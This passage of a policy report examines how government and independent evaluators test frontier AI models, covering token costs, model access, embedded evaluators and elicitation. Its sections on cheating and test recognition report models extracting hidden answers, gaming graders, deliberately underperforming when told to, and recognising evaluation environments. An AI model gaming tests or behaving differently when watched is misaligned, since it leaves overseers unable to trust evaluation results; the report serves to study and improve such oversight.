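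The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because it is longer than any task the models had attempted in the suite. An earlier AISI post put the longest task at 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so a higher limit can't reveal much more about models like these on the same tasks. UK AISI would need harder tasks, which take staff time to build.

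A company and a government can also get different results for the same model because they set different token limits. Readers often can't check for this, because many publications omit the limit. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including companies' system cards and public leaderboards, and found no token limit in 42 of them.

### What a test costs

The price of a test is the number of tasks, times the attempts per task, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. Suppose an evaluator sets 100 tasks and allows 10 attempts at each, and every attempt uses 10 million tokens at $10 per million. Each attempt then costs $100, and all 1,000 cost $100,000. The next table compares the cost at higher limits with CAISI's appropriation and UK AISI's 2025/26 budget.

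| Tokens per attempt | Cost of the test | Share of $10m (CAISSI) | Share of £66m, or $89m (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | $1m | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 billion | $10m | 100% | 11% |

On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, AISI notes that one recent model used as many as a billion tokens, an extreme amount.

These costs are for testing one model for one kind of risk. An evaluator that tested ten models a year for four kinds of risk, at 100 million tokens per attempt, would pay $40 million, which is four times CAISI's appropriation and about 45 percent of UK AISI's budget.

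Real tests have been cheaper than this. In the March study, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At the assumed price, 50 million tokens would cost $500. Some attempts end well before the limit, and an agent rereads much of the same text at every step, which developers charge less for. For each million tokens, OpenAI charges $10 for new input to GPT-6 Astra, $1 for input stored from an earlier step and $50 for output, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If 95 percent of the tokens were stored input, 4 percent new input and 1 percent output, the average price would be just under $2 per million. The $40 million programme would then cost about $8 million. UK AISI could afford that, but it would take most of CAISSI's appropriation.

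Even ten attempts per task give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many attempts and cost roughly four times as much. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop to reduce wasted attempts by stopping tests where the estimate is already precise and continuing them where the uncertainty is high.

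A set of mathematics tests from September 2026 gives an independent check on the scale of these costs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per attempt. If a model spent the full $300 on every problem, its run would cost $20,400. Ten such attempts per problem would cost $204,000, within the example's range of $100,000 to $1 million.

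The results also show that a test with a spending limit can miss problems a model is able to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the standard run, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more. Every solution to those three cost over $300, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

Even the $300 limit was hard to enforce. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* calculated Astra's costs at the rates for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's prices were about twice as high, and the attempts that reached the limit had really cost $545 to $572 each. At the real prices, Astra's standard run cost about $37,000. The paper later corrected the scores by excluding a solution that had cost $405. Government evaluators who pay for tokens before a model's release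 could have the same problem, because they may have to plan a test without knowing its price.

### Public money and company credits

Either the public or the tested company pays for the tokens. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to publish what it spends on tokens or which developers give it free access to their models. The clearest public example of company support is the AI Biosecurity Lab's £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than three times UK AISI's planned budget for 2026/27. The credits probably cost the two companies less than their face value, since the companies pay only for the chips and electricity.

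Credits let a small institute run tests it couldn't otherwise afford, but they also give the company providing them some influence over the result. With $100,000 of credits, the 100-task test in the example is limited to 10 million tokens per attempt. In UK AISI's March study, that limit would have hidden the successes on about 8 percent of the tasks. The company's model would get a lower, more reassuring score even if no one interfered with the test.

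Credits usually work only on the donor's models, so an institute that relies on them may test a company's models less thoroughly if the company donates fewer credits. Those models could then look safer than the ones tested more thoroughly. Staff may also worry that a developer will stop donating credits after a harsh report, although there seems to be no public case of a developer withdrawing them for that reason.

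An evaluator that pays in cash doesn't have to worry about the next grant of credits, but it still depends on the developer, which runs the model and can slow or end access. There is also a fair argument that taxpayers shouldn't pay a company to have its own product tested. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to commit a fixed amount of credits before testing starts, and for the evaluator to choose the tasks and publish the token limit. The evaluator would still need some public money to continue a test if the credits run out while the model's results are still improving.

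### Computing for safety inside companies

A developer's own testers don't have to buy tokens at list price. Anthropic spent about $1 million every half hour on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A company that size can easily afford the larger test in the example, but its safety staff may not get priority over the company's other uses for the same chips.

No frontier developer appears to publish the share of its computing power that it uses for safety. Even a published share could be misleading, since a company with many customers could report a large figure mainly because it runs classifiers to screen their requests.

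OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research. A new "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to do the work. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been short of computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

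Outsiders could not check the promise, since OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it had secured or how much the team used. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, a tenfold growth in the company's computing power would have reduced the pledged share to 2 percent of the new total.

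## Access to the model and time to learn it

Only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, and its staff know things about the model that an outsider can't buy. A government evaluator therefore depends on agreements with companies, and on the politics around them, as much as on staff and tokens. In September 2026, UK AISI, the best-funded government evaluator, did not have access to some of the newest American models, although testers in the United States did.

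### What company staff know

In November 2026 OpenAI listed what outside assessors might see while working in its offices. The list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes saved versions of the models, the code behind them, the data used to train and test them, the company's monitoring tools, internal documents and conversations with the staff who did the work. Company researchers use these every day, but a tester who sends prompts to a finished model over the internet has none of them.

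A high test score may mean only that the training data included the test questions, or close copies, and the model remembered the answers. Training methods can also mislead testers. A company that penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions may only teach it to stop writing them down. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants to check for this, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes an analysis of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misbehaviour.

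Earlier checkpoints let staff compare a model before and after safety training to see whether a dangerous ability is gone or the model has only learned to refuse. Staff can also see how fast the ability grew, which helps them guess what the next model will do.

Logs of internal use record what the model did on real work, often before anyone outside the company had access to it. They can contain rare failures that a test of a few hundred tasks would miss. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in a lawsuit in November that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. Evaluators can't look for such incidents if all they can do is test the finished model.

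A developer's staff can also read a model's full reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Customers usually get a summary at most. Staff already know the model's weaknesses, such as which jailbreaks worked last month and which tools it handles badly. Outsiders have to use part of a short testing period to rediscover them.

### Levels of access

The table orders the kinds of access roughly from the least to the most.

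| Access | Questions it can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can a customer get from the model? How well do the safeguards hold? | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Early interface | The same questions, before release | Whether the final version will behave differently |
| Reduced safeguards | What can the model do when it doesn't refuse? | Whether it held back on purpose |
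| Reasoning traces | Did the model notice the test, cheat or underperform deliberately? | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Further training | What could someone get from the model by retraining it? | Which internal calculations produce the behaviour |
| Weights | What happens inside the model as it answers? | How the company trained it and uses it |
| Presence inside the company | How did training shape the model? What has it done in internal use, and would the company's monitoring catch a problem? | Whatever the company keeps off limits |

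The earlier the version testers receive, the more time the company has to act on their findings, but the less those findings may apply to the model it releases. Testers met this problem with GPT-4 in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a caveat that ARC, the group from which METR grew, would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training) before anyone could reliably judge the model's risks. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its o3 model in 2025, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Access to both solves the problem only if testers have time to repeat their work on the final version.

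OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what testers of GPT-5 received. Cyber and biology testers had versions of the model with and without safeguards. Several other organizations could read its raw reasoning, which helped them look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it has noticed it is being tested. OpenAI also shared some of its own results and, where necessary, agreed not to keep the testers' data. That agreement matters to a government because a company that stores secret test questions could end up training on them.

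Access for further training is harder to provide. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as its staff could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. The company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organizations outside the major companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers studied the method and test records over several weeks, and some of their recommendations changed the final experiment. Reviewers can find a bad method this way, but they have to trust that the company ran the experiment as described. UK AISI could probably repeat an experiment like this on a released open-weight model, since it has access to public supercomputers.

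Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart appears to hold the weights of a closed frontier model. Developers have a reason to refuse to share them, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. A tester with the weights could work without the company watching, but would have to protect them as well as the company does.

Evaluators don't always get the levels of access in order. One may have a desk at a company and still see only a few models, while another may get a model with reduced safeguards but not its reasoning traces. "Pre-deployment access" in a press release could refer to almost any row of the table except the first.

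### What government evaluators have received

In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement mentions models with reduced safeguards but not reasoning traces, further training or weights. Forty evaluations in the two and a half years since CAISI's founding is about one every three weeks, but an evaluation could be a quick check or a month's work, so the count is weak evidence of how thorough they were.

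The announcement introduced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios that they continue under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI renegotiated these older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, so the terms can change with the government's priorities.

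The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which a company can't easily do for itself. A tester checking whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon may need secret questions and answers, and can't type them into an ordinary commercial service. Specialists from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group that works on AI and national security. This lets CAISI, with 20 to 30 staff, use expertise it couldn't employ itself.

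UK AISI has had comparable access to some models. It tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Accounts conflict on how much AISI learns about a model's training.

### How long testers get

Public figures for testing time are scarce. CAISI's announcement does not give the number of days for any of its evaluations, and OpenAI's account of outside testing gives a duration only for the "multi-week" review of gpt-oss. The best-known complaint about short testing time is METR's. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR had less time with o3 and o4-mini in 2025 than with the earlier o1, and that METR expected more work would have produced higher scores.

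The length of individual attempts now sets a minimum on testing time. In UK AISI's newest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median attempt took 42.6 hours. In the full 30 days that the June executive order allows US agencies, a tester could run 16 such attempts one after another. Running them in parallel gives more data, but a tester who improves the model's tools and tries again still waits almost two days for each result. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, with a median of 15.4 hours.

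Building the test takes much longer than running it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test. An evaluator can't do that after a model arrives, so it has to guess months ahead what will be hard enough. Company staff also have to build tests, but they can watch a model improve during training and adjust.

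Time also limits what an outsider can learn from internal records. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had access to OpenAI's records, but there was too much material to read properly in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

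Testing models on a schedule separate from their launches would relieve some of the pressure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models at the time, with raw reasoning and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat this periodically, and a government could ask for the same arrangement. Periodic tests would cover models that companies use internally for months, but could miss one that a company finishes and releases between rounds.

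### The 2026 dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. American testers had access before the launch and UK AISI did not, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete of UK AISI told Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. (ITPro calls de Zoete the institute's director, so Adam Beaumont's interim appointment had presumably ended.)

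OpenAI was still cooperating. In the same letter, de Zoete wrote that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated aim was to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners such as Britain.

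A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict with that, unless US agencies had finished with the model first. METR, a private American organization, was evidently not subject to the same delay, since its report on Opus 5.5, made in partnership with Anthropic, is dated the day of the model's release.

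According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in a speech at Imperial College London that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had shared Mythos 5.1 by then. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, UK AISI's difficulties lasted at least 40 days.

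It is unclear whether the Trump administration blocked access for testers outside the United States, as Infosecurity Magazine wrote, or only requested this, as the original reports said. British ministers never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access more widely, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI, at least, has continued to give UK AISI access since October. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, and plans to run the test on other companies' models.

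More money would not have prevented the interruption. UK AISI already had about eight times CAISI's appropriation and could have paid for any number of tokens, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to partners it had approved. Once a model is on general sale, an evaluator can buy the version with safeguards on, but by then it is too late to affect the launch. The best substitute on cyber tasks was an open-weight model that was four to seven months behind in UK AISI's July comparison. Training a British frontier model would cost far more than the institute's whole budget, and tests on it would not show what Claude can do.

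The companies also had a strong reason to do what the White House asked. Three months earlier, US export controls had led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. Britain has no major developer of its own. Narayan credited the restored access to talks with the Americans, but said a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Evaluators inside the companies

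In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to many of its internal tools and records. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", intended to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

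METR's six-person team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto its findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

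METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. It based this on a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data, which it could not have obtained by testing the models through an interface. This is the clearest evidence so far that embedding can reveal an important disagreement.

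An evaluator given access to confidential information may not be able to publish all of it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, since facts about how quickly AI is improving a company's research are useful to rivals, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

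OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

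Transluce has published the most complete terms of access. Its staff will get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read raw reasoning and many past transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

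Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the pilot falls short of that pledge but welcomes the choice of evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

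Embedded evaluators could have studied Mythos 5.1 while UK AISI waited, but this would have helped the British government only if the evaluators could share their findings with it. Transluce's published terms do not mention giving any government a copy of the findings. Ministers may therefore have to rely on the same redacted version as everyone else, unless a company agrees to share more or to admit government staff as well.

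### Legal access in the EU

The EU has a legal right to access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models), or when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. It can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it must give reasons and set a deadline. In the table's terms, the Commission can clearly demand an interface. The wording could also cover much deeper access, though a developer might challenge a demand for weights in court.

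Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, with revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million, less than three days of its spending on computing early that year. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, so a fine in 2027 could exceed $990 million. The power is too new for anyone to know how developers will respond when the Commission uses it.

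The EU AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market and exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market. Embedded evaluators can therefore see a model months before the AI Office has a clear right to it, and can also see how the company uses models it never sells. But the Office doesn't need an invitation, and a company can't end the Office's access because relations have worsened. If the US government asked a developer to withhold from the Office a model already on sale in Europe, the developer would have to refuse the request, pay the fine or withdraw the model from the EU.

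A similar British law would let UK AISI demand access to any frontier model on sale in Britain, including Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models from the day of their release. It probably would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, which no organization outside the United States had when it launched.

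## The skill of drawing out what a model can do

Two teams can test the same model with the same access and token limit and still report different scores, often because one team is better at elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) calls this work "part science, part craft" and adds that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

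### One software task, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model fixes bugs. In one task, a calendar program shows every meeting an hour late after the clocks change in spring. The model has to correct the code, and the tester then runs hidden checks to see whether the calendar works.

The tester starts with a plain prompt containing the bug report, the code and a request to fix it. The model answers in a single response. It may guess the wrong cause, or it may write a good fix in a format that the scoring program can't read, which counts as a failure.

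Better instructions prevent some of these failures. The tester tells the model which version of the programming language the calendar uses and what form the answer should take, and asks it to find the cause before changing anything.

Tools let the model check its work. With a command line, it can run the calendar, set the date to late March, reproduce the error and test whether its fix works.

A scaffold is a program that lets the model work in stages. For the calendar, it might have the model write a plan, make the change and pass the code to a second copy of the model for review. If the second copy finds a mistake, the scaffold sends the work back.

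The tester can also have the model write five separate fixes and submit the best one. The tester has to choose it in a way that a real user could. Running the calendar's existing tests on each fix is fair, but using the hidden checks isn't, because a real user wouldn't have them.

Finally, the tester can train the model further on thousands of other bugs and their correct fixes. This requires the model's weights or a training service from the developer, so outside testers often can't take this step.

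Testers usually repeat the same steps many times, reading the record of what the model did, changing a prompt or a tool, and running the task again. If they adjust the prompt until the model fixes these particular bugs, the score will overstate how well it fixes bugs in general. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the tasks into three groups to prevent this. Testers explore with two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70 to 80 percent of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent unseen for the final score. The network, whose members include Britain and the United States, lists failure to separate the groups among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

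### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the best achievable score minus the score the tester obtained. Suppose the calendar bug is one of 100 similar tasks, and the best score anyone could get from this model is 76. The scores in the table are invented.

| Last step the tester took | Tasks solved | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20 | 56 |
| Better instructions | 30 | 46 |
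| Tools | 50 | 26 |
| Work in stages | 62 | 14 |
| Choosing among five attempts | 70 | 6 |
| Further training | 76 | 0 |

If the developer's policy requires extra protection for any model that scores above 60, a tester who stops at tools will report that the model doesn't need it, even though going one step further would show that it does.

In a real test nobody knows the best achievable score, so people measure a team's gap against the best score anyone has reached. This makes the calculated gap a minimum. If one team gets 50 and another gets 70, the first team's gap is at least 20 points, and it is larger if the model can score above 70.

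The best achievable score also depends on who is using the model. UK AISI uses elicitation experiments to estimate what attackers with different skills and resources could get from a model. Someone with a chatbot subscription can write better prompts but can't retrain the model, while a government with a stolen copy of the weights can do both. An evaluator's score may therefore be close to the best the subscriber could get but far below what the government could.

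Evaluators have known about this problem for years. An early testing protocol from METR (2024) included guidance on allowing for elicitation gaps. UK AISI also cites research that compared the gains from elicitation with those from training the model with 5 to 20 times as much computing power.

### How much better elicitation changes scores

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same questions. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and combining them with information in a file. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between planning and acting. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools. Starace planned three attempts at each of 139 questions with every scaffold and registered his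 predictions before collecting the data.

On the harder questions, the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds ranged from 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7's difference was 14 points, but a software fault had interrupted many of its attempts with the two more elaborate scaffolds, and the scoring had counted these as wrong. When Starace excluded the affected attempts, Opus's difference rose to 28 points on the harder questions and fell from 13 points to 3 on the easier ones. A tester who missed the fault would have underestimated the scaffold's effect on the harder questions and overestimated it on the easier ones.

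On the harder questions, Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. Some of the difference between scaffolds may be due to their tools, because ReAct came with a web browser and the others with a search tool and a text editor. Starace also ran all the models with their reasoning mode off to save money, and the differences might change with it on.

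Software tests show effects of a similar size. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that in late 2024 the best publicly known scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40 percent compared with a minimal scaffold. Until then, the newest model with a minimal scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best agent, so a tester with basic tools could have been a generation behind.

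That advantage has since shrunk, and UK AISI doesn't know why. Scaffolds may matter less for newer models, the benchmark may have become too easy to show a difference, or scaffold builders may not have caught up with the latest models. Starace's more recent results are a reason not to assume that scaffolds matter less.

Letting a model answer again also raises its score. In their study of token limits, McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's first answer with the best it eventually gave. The average gain was 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 without it.

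The tester has to judge which of these conditions is realistic. A hacker knows at once whether an attack worked, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might not discover a mistake for weeks. The tester also has to decide which answer to score. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so scoring the last answer gives a lower result than scoring the best.

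Model rankings appear more robust than scores to a change of scaffold. A 2026 study by Ndzomga, cited by Starace, covered 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. A government test with mediocre elicitation may therefore be good enough to show which of two models is better at hacking, but not whether either is dangerous.

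### Cheating and how to score it

Extra effort can't settle every question about a score, because testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at a 50 percent success rate (UK AISI uses 80 percent). METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

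| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with software skills it didn't show. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the two higher estimates are far above what the tests can measure.

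METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. That was sensible, but it means the outside tester relied partly on the developer's own results.

CAISI had found cheating in its own records the year before. In November 2025 two of its researchers, Hamin and Edelman, described how the centre used an AI tool to search old transcripts for it. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works. One kind is solution contamination, in which the model finds the answer somewhere, for example in an online guide to a hacking challenge. The other is grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for example by crashing a server when it was supposed to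 exploit a particular flaw.

Successful cheating affected at least 0.3 percent of the transcripts on a hacking benchmark called Cybench and about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. It affected at least 4.8 percent on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. The first two rates would hardly change a score, but the third could affect a comparison between two models with similar scores.

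Preventing cheating also takes judgement, because a rule that is too strict can hide real ability. CAISI had told models not to look up further details of the flaw in CVE-Bench, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code and study it. Its new rules, quoted in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, allow models to do the same but forbid looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. A model that crashes the server without using the flaw now fails the task. CAISI also decided to run coding tests entirely offline, and to limit internet use in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites.

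The UK AI Security Institute found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, that every model it analysed tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of its attempts. This rate isn't comparable with CAISI's, which covers only successful cheating.

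Asking the models about their cheating afterwards isn't a reliable check, because they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. UK AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it believes that no successful cheating has gone unnoticed in those results. This checking delays publication, which is a problem when testers have only a few weeks before a launch.

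It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI cites a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests, and the stronger models generally cheated more often. UK AISI saw no such trend among the five models it tested and thinks a model's training matters more than its ability, but five models are too few to rule the trend out. Models may also behave differently when a task has no honest solution.

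### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if something in a task suggests that it is a test. Its score is then a weaker guide to what it would do in ordinary use, and could be too high or too low. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent running in a closed-off part of its research platform had identified the institute by name, despite initial measures to prevent this.

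The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to report any sign that a model recognised a test and to discuss how this might have affected the result. The absence of such signs is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because a model can do so without mentioning it. As of December 2025, UK AISI had found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted.

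### Who is better placed to do it

Developers have the advantage of knowing their own models, and they build much of this knowledge into the coding agents they sell. They can also train the models further. In an appendix to its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often lacks the access needed to train them further, doesn't use as much computing power as it could and doesn't always try custom scaffolds.

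Custom scaffolds take time to tune. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study of time horizons, and did less tuning for the others. That work would take one engineer half or more of the 30 days that US agencies can have with a model before release.

A developer has less reason to be thorough when testing for dangerous abilities than for useful ones. A high coding score attracts customers, whereas a high score on a weapons test means more safeguards and perhaps a delayed launch. So even a developer skilled at elicitation may not use that skill fully on the tests that matter most to a government.

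Government testers see models from several companies, so they can take a technique that worked on one company's model and try it on another's. They may also notice when a good score depends on a developer's own scaffold. Some of their senior staff have worked at those companies, and that experience also helps, although it becomes dated as the models change.

They also share tools. Inspect, which UK AISI released as open source in 2024, handles much of the routine work of a test: sending prompts, giving the model tools, running long conversations and scoring the answers. Starace and McFadyen's team both used it. UK AISI has since added a collection of ready-made tests (Inspect Evals), a toolkit for running agents in closed environments, and two programs for analysing transcripts (Scout and Transect). In November 2024 it also offered to pay outsiders for new tests and scaffolds.

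Shared tools save small teams from building everything themselves and make results easier to compare, but evaluators still need skill to use them well. Starace had to modify Inspect before Gemini could use Google search together with the other tools. If several institutes use the same default scaffold and it suits a model badly, they will all get the same low score, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

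### The same model, tested by its developer and by others

Governments keep many of their tests secret, which is partly why it is hard to find public cases in which a developer and a government evaluator ran the same test on the same model. The best-known comparison involves a private tester, Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent.

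Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more test-time compute. Epoch and OpenAI had also used different sets of problems, and the released o3 was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Any of these could explain part of the 15-point difference, so it would be wrong to call all of it an elicitation gap or to conclude that OpenAI had invented its score.

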